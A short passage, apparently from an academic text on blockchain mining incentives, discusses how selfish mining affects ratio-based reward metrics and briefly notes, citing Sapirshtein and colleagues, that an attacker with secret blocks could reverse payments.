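Before optimizing a share, a designer should compare the numerator N, the denominator D and the elapsed time under the current policy and under one that exploits the ratio. For the selfish miner, this comparison would show both N and D falling over the first 1,000 intervals. The designer should then find out what, if anything, restores D, and how long that takes. If nothing restores D and the goal is income, the designer should use time as the denominator from the start.

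The numerator, N, counts only accepted blocks, so it leaves out some of what an attacker can gain. Sapirshtein and colleagues point out that an attacker with secret blocks can sometimes reverse a payment after receiving the goods. A miner below the calculated threshold might therefore still profit from an attack.
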